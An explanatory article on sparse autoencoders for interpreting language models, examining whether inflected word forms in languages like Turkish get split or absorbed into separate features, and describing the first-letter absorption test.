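# Morphological richness and the splitting of features in learned dictionaries

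## What is a learned dictionary, and what makes a language morphologically rich?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The SAE rebuilds each list from a few entries in a large dictionary, which it has learned from many such lists. Researchers call each entry a feature and hope it stands for one concept a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal language.

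The standard examples of features come from English, where a noun has few forms, such as "book" and "books". Turkish has *kitap* 'book', *kitaplar* 'books', *kitapta* 'in the book', *kitabım* 'my book', *kitaplarımızdan* 'from our books', and dozens more. A dictionary learned from a model that handles Turkish might have one feature for *kitap* that is active on every form, or a separate feature for each form. If each form has its own feature, a person who finds one of them and labels it "book" will miss most of the Turkish text about books. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether the forms of a word share a feature, so most of the evidence is indirect.

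### Activations and superposition

Before text enters a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values for one token at one layer are that token's activations at that layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small models, in which *d* is 512 and 1,024.

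Interpreting such a vector one number at a time, or the model one neuron at a time, often works poorly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One proposed explanation is superposition. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. If a model represents each concept as a direction, and only a few concepts are present at any moment, it can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them. If many concepts were active at once, the interference would cancel the gain, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. On this account, a neuron looks muddled because it contributes to many directions, so the task is to find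 those directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector *x* into a list of feature strengths *f(x)*, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of *x*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The *W*s are matrices and the *b*s are constant offsets, all learned in training. The function σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. Written out feature by feature, the second equation becomes

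$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i* and *m* is the width, the number of features in the dictionary. Each feature therefore has an encoder side, which settles when it is active, and a decoder side, which settles what it adds to the reconstruction. The two need not agree, and absorption, described below, depends on their coming apart.

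The width is normally much larger than *d*, since the point is to recover more concepts than there are dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on one layer of 512 neurons. With so many directions to choose from, countless combinations would rebuild *x* equally well, and something has to select among them. That is the job of sparsity. The usual training loss, given in this form by Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, has two terms:

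$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the feature strengths, weighted by the constant α. A higher α leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The penalty also lowers every strength, including those of features that should be active. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping only the *K* largest strengths for each token and setting the rest to zero.

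L0 is the average number of features active on one token, and it is small compared with the total number of features in the dictionary. One SAE examined in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) has about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, so on average about 0.4 per cent of its features are active on a token.

The loss combines a reconstruction error with a measure of how much of the dictionary is active. Neither term measures meaning, so researchers rely on sparsity to produce concepts as a by-product, which it often does. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call sparsity "only an imperfect proxy for interpretability" and describe three ways it can fail.

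### Splitting, absorption and composition

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features cover a concept that one feature could cover. Bricken and colleagues named it in 2023, after comparing dictionaries of different widths trained on the same model. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The one with 4,096 features had three. One was active mostly on the letters and another on the digits, while the third picked out base64 strings that decode into readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

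Bricken and colleagues see this splitting more as a gain in resolution than as a fault. They conjecture that the model itself has clusters of very similar directions, and that a narrow dictionary summarizes each cluster. The base64 case gives them some support, because the split partly followed a difference that affects the model's output. The digit feature and the letter feature predicted largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gave much less weight to another digit coming next. Bussmann and colleagues are more concerned about splitting. In their example, a feature for punctuation marks is replaced by separate features for commas, periods and question marks, which leaves the dictionary with no feature for punctuation in general, even though the model may well use that category. They also cite a finding that when an SAE's width doubles, only a third of the features in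 the larger SAE represent new concepts.

Both readings are possible when a feature splits by inflection. *Kitap* ('book') and *kitaplar* ('books') play different roles in a sentence, so separate features for them could reflect something the model computes. But if no feature covers both words, the dictionary is missing the meaning they share.

Absorption is harder to notice because a general feature can look sound in a handful of examples yet fail to activate on exceptions that nobody would think to check. Chanin and colleagues, who coined the term, found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on nearly every S-word in a test prompt, but not on "short". The dictionary also had a feature for the word "short", whose decoder direction contained a component of the "starts with S" direction, so that one feature represented both the word and its first letter. *Attribution-Guided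 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025) gives a more recent example, in which a feature for numerical quantities stops responding to dates and percentages once those have features of their own.

Chanin and colleagues attribute this to hierarchy. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the feature for "short" can include the contribution of the general "starts with S" feature without ever adding it to the wrong word.

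Composition, which doesn't require a hierarchy, merges two independent properties that occur together. The dictionary then has one feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle". When a red triangle appears, the merged feature rebuilds the activation with fewer active entries. Bussmann and colleagues report that all three problems get worse as dictionaries get wider, since a wider dictionary has more entries available for special cases.

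### Lexemes, forms and paradigms

To say what this would mean for *kitap*, we have to distinguish the word from its forms. *On the Diachronic Stability of Irregularity in Inflectional Morphology* (2018) treats each item in a lexicon as a triple of lexeme, slot and form. The lexeme is the word considered apart from its inflection. The slot is the bundle of grammatical values, such as present tense, third person and singular, that specifies how the word is inflected. The form is the string of letters. In the paper's example, "walked" fills the past-tense slot of the verb "walk". All the triples that share a lexeme make up its paradigm.

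Only properties that vary count as inflection. McCarthy, Silfverberg and colleagues (2018) note in *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* that the word for 'onion' is feminine in both German and Spanish, whatever the sentence. Its gender is therefore fixed for the lexeme, while the speaker chooses its number each time.

*Kitaplar* combines the lexeme *kitap* with the value plural. A dictionary could represent it with a factored code, which has one feature for *kitap* and another for plural that is shared with every other plural noun. Or it could have a whole-form feature that activates only on *kitaplar*. The whole-form feature is a case of composition, because lexeme and number are independent choices. It also involves absorption if the dictionary has a plural feature that activates on other nouns but does not activate on *kitaplar*, and splitting if each form of *kitap*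 has its own feature and there is none for the lexeme. These classifications are inferences from the English definitions, which were not written with inflection in mind.

A word can have fewer distinct forms than slots. English verbs have five slots in the scheme of McCarthy and colleagues, and "prove" fills them with five different forms: "prove", "proves", "proved", "proven" and "proving". The paradigm of "walk" has only four distinct forms, as *Learning to Learn Morphological Inflection for Resource-Poor Languages* (2020) points out, because "walked" is both the past tense and the past participle. Linguists use the term syncretism when one form serves several grammatical values. Spanish *mandaba* can mean 'I commanded' or 'he, she or it commanded', and Polish *książki* can mean 'of a book' or 'books'.

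Syncretism is common, for example in case, the marking of a noun's role in the sentence. *Case Syncretism*, by Baerman and Brown, reports nouns, pronouns or adjectives with a single form for two or more cases in 40 of the 75 surveyed languages that mark case. Syncretism also helps test what a feature responds to. If a feature is active on *książki* in both meanings, it may be tracking only the spelling. If it is active on other plurals, and on *książki* only when the word means 'books', the model must have inferred the number from context.

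### Isolating, agglutinative and fusional languages

Languages differ in how much information they put into a word and in how they combine it. Bickel and Nichols, in *Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb*, contrast English "painted", where an ending marks the tense, with "will paint", where a separate word does. Isolating languages mostly use separate words. Agglutinative languages build words from pieces that each express roughly one grammatical value. In fusional languages, one ending expresses several values at once and can't be divided further.

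| Type | Example | Pieces | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating | Mandarin *xǐzǎo* | bathe (no ending; the separate word *bu* negates it) | 'bathe' |
| Agglutinative | Turkish *kitaplarımızdan* | *kitap-lar-ımız-dan*, book-plural-our-from | 'from our books' |
| Fusional | Polish *książkom* | *książk-om*, book-dative.plural | 'to books' |

The difference affects how plausible a factored code is. Turkish writes each factor as a separate suffix, such as *-lar* for plural and *-dan* for 'from'. In the Polish word *książkom*, the ending *-om* marks both dative and plural. A model could still represent plural and dative as two separate directions, but the spelling does not separate them, and a single feature for "dative plural" would fit the text just as well.

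These three labels are only a rough guide. Bickel and Nichols warn that the traditional scale from isolating to fusional combines several properties that vary independently, including how tightly a marker attaches to its word and how many values it expresses. Even Turkish has ambiguous forms, such as *kitapları*, which can mean 'his books', 'their book', or 'the books' as the object of a verb.

### How many forms?

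A morphologically rich language has many forms per lexeme, each expressing several grammatical values. According to Fam (2023), in *Analogical grids*, Basque verbs can have more than 500 forms, while English verbs usually have fewer than five. *Mukayese* (2022), a set of benchmarks for Turkish, reports that a Turkish noun can have more than 100 forms and a Turkish verb even more.

Such totals depend heavily on what is counted. For Archi, a language of the Caucasus, McCarthy and colleagues give a verb paradigm of over 1,500,000 slots, while *Learning to Learn Morphological Inflection for Resource-Poor Languages*, citing the same linguist, puts the number of forms in the thousands "even by a conservative count". A more stable measure is the number of grammatical categories that the most heavily inflected verb form can express. Bickel and Nichols count 0 for Vietnamese, 2 for English (tense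 and agreement) and up to 13 for Koasati, a Native American language. Of their 145 languages, 116 fall in bands above English's, so English is an unusually poor language for finding problems that inflection causes.

Two numbers, six cases and seven possessor settings (none, 'my', 'your' and so on) give *kitap* at least 84 slots. For a thousand such nouns, a factored code needs a thousand lexeme features and at most 15 for the grammatical values, since the nouns share them. A code with a whole-form feature for every slot would need 84,000, too many for the 65,000-feature SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested.

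That second figure is a maximum, and real text stays far below it because most forms of most words hardly ever occur. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* cites a Hungarian corpus of 500,000 words in which the most frequent noun appeared in only 51 of its 714 possible forms. An SAE can only learn features for what appears in its training text, so rare forms are unlikely to get their own features, even if common forms do.

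Turkish data support this too. Altinok (2025), in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca*, ran an automatic analyser on a large collection of Turkish test material and found 1,095 distinct bundles of inflectional values. Words in this material averaged 2.25 morphemes (meaningful pieces), and one in twenty had five or more. The variety of inflection is therefore large, but a typical word has only a stem and about one ending.

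Altinok also counted distinct words and distinct lemmas, or dictionary headwords, in the Turkish datasets and the English datasets they were modeled on. In the collection of paraphrased news sentences, English has about 1.2 distinct words per lemma and Turkish has 2.3, although the Turkish set is smaller. For paired questions from the web, the figures are 1.1 and 2.7. The gap is clear in six of the eight datasets and close to zero in the other two. Even where Turkish has about twice as many forms per lemma, the difference is much smaller than the paradigm tables would suggest.

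A large paradigm need not be difficult either. *On the Complexity and Typology of Inflectional Morphological Systems* (2018) distinguishes the number of forms from how hard they are to predict, and notes that speakers can often work out one form from another, so they need to memorise few. McCarthy and colleagues describe a classic 1958 experiment in which participants correctly inflected invented nouns such as "wug", which shows that people do not rely on storing every form. A model that had learned the Turkish endings equally well would likely represent them separately from the stems, but an SAE trained to be sparse may still merge them.

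### Tokens, probes and overlap

Tokenization complicates this. "Books" often reaches a model as one token, with one activation vector for the SAE to decompose. *Kitaplarımızdan* is likely to be split into several tokens, and the splits may not fall on the boundaries between endings. Altinok notes that tokenizers break up Turkish words more than English ones. For a split word, the SAE receives one vector per token, and the full form is available at the last token only if the model has carried the earlier pieces forward. Splitting could encourage a factored code by giving each ending its own token. It could also mean that a feature that looks like "ablative" (the case of *-dan*, 'from') responds only to the letters *dan*.

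Studies of this question often use a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on words it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. Success does not show that the model uses the information, or that any SAE feature corresponds to it.

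Jaccard overlap compares two sets of features by dividing the number they share by the number found in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose that 50 features are active on "book" and 50 on "books", with 40 in common. Together the two sets contain 60 distinct features, so their overlap is 40/60, or about 0.67. Under a factored code, forms of one lexeme should overlap more than forms of unrelated lexemes in similar sentences, because they share at least the lexeme feature. The comparison with unrelated lexemes is necessary because some features are active on almost any noun, so even unrelated nouns overlap.

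## Why might a sparse dictionary give each form of a word its own feature?

An SAE's training loss penalizes active features. If one feature can rebuild a word's activation as accurately as four can, a dictionary that uses the one feature has a lower loss, even if a person would find the four easier to understand.

### The saving on one word

The word *kitaplarımızda*, 'in our books', consists of *kitap* 'book', *-lar* for the plural, *-ımız* 'our' and *-da* for the locative, the case that means 'in'. As an illustration, suppose that a model has one direction for each of these four pieces of meaning. Each direction has length 1, all four are at right angles to each other, and the activation for the word is their sum:

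$$x = d_{\text{book}} + d_{\text{plural}} + d_{\text{our}} + d_{\text{in}}$$

A factored code rebuilds *x* with four active features, each with strength 1, so the L0 for this token is 4. The L1, which is the sum of the strengths and the quantity in the usual sparsity penalty, is also 4.

A whole-form feature for *kitaplarımızda* would point straight along *x*. By Pythagoras, *x* has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, so a feature whose decoder direction has length 1 needs a strength of 2 to rebuild it. The L0 is now 1 and the L1 is 2, with exactly the same reconstruction. (The decoder direction has to have a fixed length for this comparison to mean anything. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, fix it at 1 because an SAE could otherwise "cheat" on the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with long directions.)

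With *n* directions instead of four, the factored code has an L1 of *n* and the whole-form feature has an L1 of √*n*.

| Word | Directions | L1, factored | L1, whole-form | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *kitap* 'book' | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *kitaplar* 'books', or English "books" | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| *kitaplarımız* 'our books' | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.27 |
| *kitaplarımızda* 'in our books' | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

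The saving from merging features grows faster than the number of morphemes in a word, which is the basic reason to expect more feature splitting in a morphologically rich language. TopK SAEs have no L1 term, but they have a similar incentive. A merged feature uses one of the *K* permitted entries instead of four, leaving three to reconstruct something else.

The whole-form feature also has to stay off on every other word. Its encoder can do this easily by counting how many of the four directions are present, subtracting 3 and doubling the result, which gives 2 for *kitaplarımızda* and zero or less for the rest. Keeping the four general features off on this one form is harder. Before the ReLU, an encoder computes only a weighted sum plus a constant, so the plural feature's value for *kitaplarımızda* must equal its value for *kitaplarımız* ('our books') plus its value for *kitaplarda* ('in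 books') minus its value for *kitaplar* ('books'). If the feature has strength 1 on those three words, it must also have strength 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 on *kitaplarımızda*.

In this idealized setting, a gap in the plural feature would have to cover a block of related forms, such as every plural form of *kitap*. A gap at a single long form could occur only if the model had a direction specific to that form. This condition is met in the "short" example from Chanin and colleagues, where the word "short" has its own direction besides the one for its first letter. Nobody appears to have checked whether gaps in real dictionaries follow paradigms in this way.

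### How many features would each code need?

Suppose a dictionary must cover 10,000 Turkish nouns. A whole-form code needs 840,000 features, based on the 84 forms per noun counted earlier. A factored code needs 10,000 features for the lexemes and 12 for the endings: one for the plural, six for the possessors and five for the cases other than the bare nominative. (The unmarked settings, such as singular, need no feature if the model treats them as the default.) For 10,000 English nouns with a singular and a plural, a whole-form code needs 20,000 features and a factored code needs 10,001.

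Common SAE widths are 16,384, 65,536 and 131,072 features. The last three columns give each code's size as a multiple of those widths.

| Code | Features | 16,384 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, factored | 10,001 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| English, whole-form | 20,000 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Turkish, factored | 10,012 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Turkish, whole-form | 840,000 | 51.3 | 12.8 | 6.4 |

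So an SAE could give every form of every English noun its own feature. A dictionary of 65,536 entries would hold all 20,000 noun forms with more than two-thirds of its entries left over. The widest Turkish dictionary in the table could cover the full paradigms of only 1,560 nouns, and that would leave no room for verbs, syntax or topics. The Turkish dictionaries are too small to hold one feature per form, so the worry that they would fill up this way is wrong in its simplest version.

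Merging can still help when the dictionary is too small to give every form its own feature. A code can keep one feature for each lexeme but merge the endings with each other, so that *kitaplarımızda* activates a *kitap* feature and a single feature for "plural, our, in". This code has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 1 + √3, or 2.73, which is 63 per cent of the maximum saving in L1. All 10,000 nouns share the same 83 combinations of endings, so the code needs 10,083 features, only 71 more than the factored one. Altinok counted 1,095 distinct bundles of inflectional values in Turkish text, so such a code would probably stay small even with verbs included.

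Judging by the sizes of the codes, the general features for plural or locative are at more risk of splitting than the lexeme features. A Turkish dictionary might well have an intact feature for *kitap* but no feature that is active on all plurals. No study has tested this inference.

### Which forms are frequent enough?

An SAE of fixed width can't hold everything that would lower its loss, so it matters how much each possible feature would contribute. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating a limited number of entries. In their simplest case a concept is either present or absent, and it is present on a fraction *p* of the data. If the dictionary has no feature for the concept, the loss is 1 whenever it occurs. If the dictionary has one, the loss falls to the penalty weight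 α. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by

$$p\,(1 - \alpha)$$

and the best dictionary with *N* entries covers the *N* most frequent concepts.

A whole-form feature is worth less than that, since the general features already rebuild the word without it. All it can do is reduce the penalty. For a form that combines *n* directions and makes up a fraction *p* of the tokens, the gain is

$$p\,\alpha\,(n - \sqrt{n})$$

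This second formula extends the model of Michaud and colleagues, who assume no absorption to keep their mathematics simple. With α at 0.1, a feature for *kitaplarımızda* is worth 0.2*p*, while a feature for a concept that the dictionary lacks is worth 0.9*p*. The form would have to be 4.5 times as frequent as the missing concept for its feature to be worth as much. "Books" or *kitaplar*, whose feature is worth less, would have to be about 15 times as frequent.

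A proof by Chanin and colleagues supports the claim that the gain depends on frequency. It covers a general feature and a narrower one that never occurs without it. Let *p*<sub>11</sub> be the share of inputs on which both are present, *p*<sub>10</sub> the share on which only the general one is, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The expected L1 of the two features is

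$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

and the reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ. More absorption always lowers the loss, in proportion to how often the two occur together. (The proof lets the narrower feature's decoder direction grow longer than 1. With the length fixed, complete absorption saves 0.59 per joint occurrence instead of 1, as in the table above, but the loss still falls all the way.)

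A wider SAE has room for rarer concepts. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) measured how often each feature is active in a set of openly available SAEs. The frequencies closely follow a Zipf curve, on which a feature's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the feature at rank 131,072 is active about an eighth as often as the one at rank 16,384. In the wider dictionary, the more common concepts already have features. The next entry would otherwise go to a rarer concept, so a word form that is eight times rarer can get its own feature. This would help to explain why Bussmann and colleagues find that merging gets worse with width.

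The rarer features Ayonrinde examined, those past about rank 20,000, are active less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde suggests that rarely active features receive few training updates, which makes them less useful and so even less active, until some stop activating altogether, or die. In one dictionary of 34 million features that the paper cites, 64.7 per cent were dead. A feature for a rare Turkish form could also die, even if keeping it would slightly reduce the loss.

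Rich inflection increases the saving each time a form occurs, but it also makes each form rarer. If a noun occurs 1,000 times in a sample of each language, spread evenly over its forms, an English feature for "books" is active 500 times and saves about 290 units of L1. In Turkish, features for all 83 inflected forms of *kitap* would together save about 1,420 units, nearly five times as much, but each would save only about 17. At a fixed width, the saving per feature is what matters, and it is far larger in English.

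In real text, as the Hungarian and Turkish counts showed, most forms of a word hardly ever occur, and a typical Turkish word has only about one ending. The Turkish forms common enough to get their own feature are therefore probably short ones such as *kitaplar* and *kitapta* ('in the book'), for which the saving is no larger than for English "books". The large savings come with long forms like *kitaplarımızda*, which are rare.

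This suggests that the most common inflected forms of the most common nouns should have their own features, and general features should handle the rest. Someone who tested a *kitap* feature only on obscure forms would find that it worked and would miss its gaps on everyday forms.

If many extra features for one concept each lower the loss a little, they could also leave fewer features for other concepts. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million entries in which the most frequent concept varies continuously, like a position on a circle, so that every extra feature for it lowers the loss slightly. The SAE learned features for only about 3 million distinct concepts and used nearly all its other entries for the most frequent one. Inflection is a milder case, since *kitap* has only 84 forms. Michaud and colleagues also leave open whether real SAEs behave like the simulation. When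 they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of adding features stopped early.

### What artificial data show

Frequency and width limit what an SAE can merge, but they don't establish that it will merge anything. Bussmann and colleagues, who propose a nested dictionary design as a remedy, argue that an SAE will merge concepts whenever they combine freely, as any colour can with any shape. They expect this even if the language model treats colour and shape as fully independent. Nouns fit this description well, since most can combine with any number, possessor and case.

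In a dictionary of merged features, the general direction remains as part of the specific ones. Bussmann and colleagues note that the decoder directions of the comma feature, the period feature and so on each contain the direction for "punctuation mark". Likewise, every whole-form feature for a plural noun would contain the plural direction, though no single feature would represent the plural on its own. An experiment cited by Chanin and colleagues gives evidence of such hidden parts in real dictionaries. A second SAE, trained on the decoder of a first, broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

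Anders and colleagues tested the idea on a minimal example. Each data point combined one feature from each of two sets of two, such as a colour and a shape. They compressed the data into two dimensions with a tiny neural network and trained SAEs on the result, using a range of learning rates and penalty weights. When the strengths of the two features varied independently, the SAEs almost always learned the four pairs instead of the four original features. When three-quarters of the data points were changed to contain only one feature, more SAEs learned the original features, but not reliably.

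Readers of the post objected that two-dimensional data of this kind vary most along the diagonals, which are the directions of the pairs, and that nothing in the data marks the original directions as the real ones. One commenter calculated that the total strength needed is √2 with the pairs and 2 with the originals, the same ratio as for "books" above. Lead author Evan Anders accepted the criticism of the first dataset, in which the two strengths always matched, and wrote that two sets of this kind were probably not the best way to study the problem.

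In the example, merging features into pairs uses no extra width, but only because two plus two happens to equal two times two. For inflection with 10,000 nouns and 84 slots, a dictionary of pairs needs 840,000 entries, whereas a dictionary of single features needs 10,012.

Chanin and colleagues got the opposite result with a different set-up. They used an SAE with four entries and four independent features in 50 dimensions, one present on 25 per cent of the inputs and the others on 5 per cent each. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly, and merging began only when they made one feature depend on another. However, the independent features usually occurred alone or not at all, and four entries left no room for combinations. Nouns fall between the two experiments because a lexeme always comes with some number and some case, as in the data of Anders and colleagues, but the combinations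 far outnumber the available entries.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a form of splitting that doesn't need combinations. In their toy model, each data point is one of two opposite vectors plus random noise in 100 dimensions. A person would want two features, one for each vector. The researchers compared the best such two-feature dictionary with a 1,000-feature dictionary whose directions they drew at random from a scaled copy of the data. The larger dictionary had the lower total loss at every penalty weight, even with unlimited data. SAEs that they trained on these data, with many dictionary entries available, also learned many features.

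The noise probably explains much of this. Two features can rebuild only the difference between the two vectors, but a thousand can also rebuild some of what makes each point unique. The model exaggerates this advantage because its noise is about five times as long as the vectors. But activations for plural nouns also differ in many ways unrelated to number, so a plural feature could split for the same reason, as easily in English as in Turkish.

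The paper reports similar splitting in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Makelov and colleagues gave the model sentences in which two people go to a store and one gives something to the other, and it had to predict the recipient's name. At one point in the model, the activations encode whether that name came first or second. This property has only two values, like singular and plural, but the SAEs split it across ten or more features. Each feature had no recognizable meaning and was active on a small, mostly separate group of sentences. Retraining the SAEs with different random seeds or data produced similar features more often than chance would, so the split was not just training noise.

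The paper also describes the extreme case, a code with one feature for each combination of properties, which is equivalent to a whole-form code. Such features are very precise, but each covers only a small fraction of the cases that share any one property, and changing one property changes the entire description. The paper's SAEs didn't learn that code. For the names in the sentences, the closest match was a code in which each feature covers a small group of names and the groups overlap. An SAE for Turkish might similarly learn features that are each active on a handful of forms from several nouns. Those features would be hard to label as either lexemes or endings.

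### Would a wider dictionary bring the general features back?

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest case against expecting lasting damage. It argues that merged features result from having too few entries or too strict a limit on how many can be active. In its example, a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, the person then needs another word, "nosidewalk", to cancel half of the first. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would work better. Similarly, a dictionary with a feature for *kitaplar* but none for *kitap* would need a "not plural" feature to represent one book.

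They prove a version of this under idealized conditions, for dictionaries with the right number of active features. As the width grows, the dictionary recovers more of the model's basic features, starting with the most frequent. The result also holds for a general feature with narrower ones beneath it. A dictionary with one entry for pets, dogs and cats learns a blurred "pet" feature. With two entries, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", but no feature for pets in general. With three, it can learn all three separately. Splitting should therefore be a middle stage as the dictionary gets wider.

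Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. One test involved the initial letter "a" and four two-letter beginnings, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 512 features, one feature was active on 88 to 100 per cent of the inputs in each group. With 2,048, the most general feature was still active on all of the "ah" inputs but on only 24 to 39 per cent of the inputs in the other groups. With 131,072, a feature for "a" reappeared and was active on 93 to 100 per cent of the inputs in every group.

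Part of that recovery comes from the sparsity setting. The smallest SAEs kept 32 features active and the largest kept 128. When the researchers let the small SAEs keep as many features active as the large ones, the dip disappeared, which they take as a sign that splitting may be mainly a result of too strict a limit on active features. This also makes their results easier to reconcile with those of Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in wider SAEs but also more in SAEs with a lower L0.

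For a language with rich inflection, the allowance may therefore matter more than the width. A factored code for *kitaplarımızda* uses four of the 32 entries, where "books" uses two. If researchers choose the allowance using English text, it could be too small for Turkish, and the SAE would merge endings that it would otherwise keep apart. How well the theory applies here is still uncertain. An embedding of a whole text is poorly suited to finding the case of one noun, and the paper proposes testing activations inside language models next. Its proof also guarantees recovery only for features that are frequent enough, which surely includes the Turkish plural but excludes many individual nouns.

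### What the example assumes

The arithmetic so far depends on four directions at right angles. Studies of whether models really have separate directions for lexeme and inflection come later, but even if they do, the angles may differ. For two directions of length 1 whose cosine similarity is *c* (0 at right angles, 1 if they coincide), the saving from merging is

$$2 - \sqrt{2 + 2c}$$

Merging two features reduces the SAE's sparsity penalty by less when their directions point partly the same way. The reduction drops from 0.59 when the cosine similarity *c* between the directions is 0 to 0.27 when *c* is 0.5, and it rises to 1 when *c* is −0.5.

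The directions may also have unequal lengths. If the plural direction is a fifth as long as the one for *kitap*, merging saves 0.18 units. This is less than before, but it is 90 per cent of what a separate plural feature would have added to the penalty. The SAE may also fail to learn the weaker feature. In the GPT-2 experiment, one location in the model held the names of both people, and the directions for the recipient's name were only slightly longer than those for the other person's. Makelov and colleagues often found a feature for each of the 216 recipient names, but never for more than 22 of the other person's names. When they shortened the recipient's directions, more features for the other names appeared.

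Assuming fixed strengths is a bigger simplification. A whole-form feature can only scale its four parts up or down together, so if the plural part is strong in one sentence and weak in the next, a single feature can't rebuild both exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that when strengths vary freely enough, no dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer active features than the model's own basic ones. An SAE only has to rebuild activations approximately, however, and it tends to use a mix of merged and basic features. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary in their toy model, the SAE still merged the two directions but kept the general feature faintly active as a correction, at 0.22 when its true strength was 1. When the true strength fell to 0.75, the feature switched off. A *kitap* feature might likewise be faint on *kitaplar* rather than absent,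 and a study that counted only cases where the feature was completely off would miss this.

Finally, the example assumes that the whole word is one token. This is often true of "books", so the full saving of 0.59 is available. If a tokenizer splits *kitaplarımızda* after *kitap*, the first token has nothing to merge, and the saving of 2 is available only at the last token, if at all. Tokenization therefore discourages whole-form features in Turkish and encourages them in English, where the most common inflected words are the most likely to stay whole.

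## How is absorption measured, and do newer dictionary designs reduce it?

To find the gaps in a feature, a researcher needs a complete list of when it should be active. Such lists are hard to make for most meanings but easy for spelling, since anyone can check whether a word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues therefore based their 2024 test of absorption on first letters, and researchers have since used versions of it to score several newer dictionary designs.

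### The first-letter test

The test mainly used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs for it, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 features. Chanin and colleagues gave the model a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter it had to name. Every test word was a single token of English letters, sometimes with a space in front. They recorded the activations at that token.

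A probe for each letter was trained on 80 per cent of the words and tested on the rest. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, so the S probe gives a reference direction for "starts with S" that does not depend on any dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues next looked for the SAE's own feature for each letter. Usually one or two features aligned with the probe's direction much more closely than the rest. A letter can legitimately have several features. In one dictionary, "starts with L" had split into a feature for capital L and a feature for lower-case l, which they don't consider a problem because both are easy to find. To detect such splits, they trained more probes on only the *k* most informative features, increasing *k* one step at a time. They scored these probes by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged words that do start with the letter)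 with recall (the share of words starting with the letter that are flagged). If an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as another main feature for that letter. For L, the second feature added about 0.08 and each later one added less than 0.01.

They could then list the words that the probe classified correctly but on which every main feature was off. A miss of this kind isn't yet absorption, because the dictionary may simply have lost the information. Chanin and colleagues had to show that some other feature was supplying it. They estimated how much the model's answer would suffer if they set each active feature to zero, measuring the answer as the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. A miss counted as absorption if the feature with the largest effect met two conditions. Its direction needed a cosine similarity above 0.025 with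 the probe's, and its effect had to exceed the runner-up's by at least 1.0. For each letter, the result is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{misses that count as absorption}}{\text{words with that letter that the probe gets right}}$$

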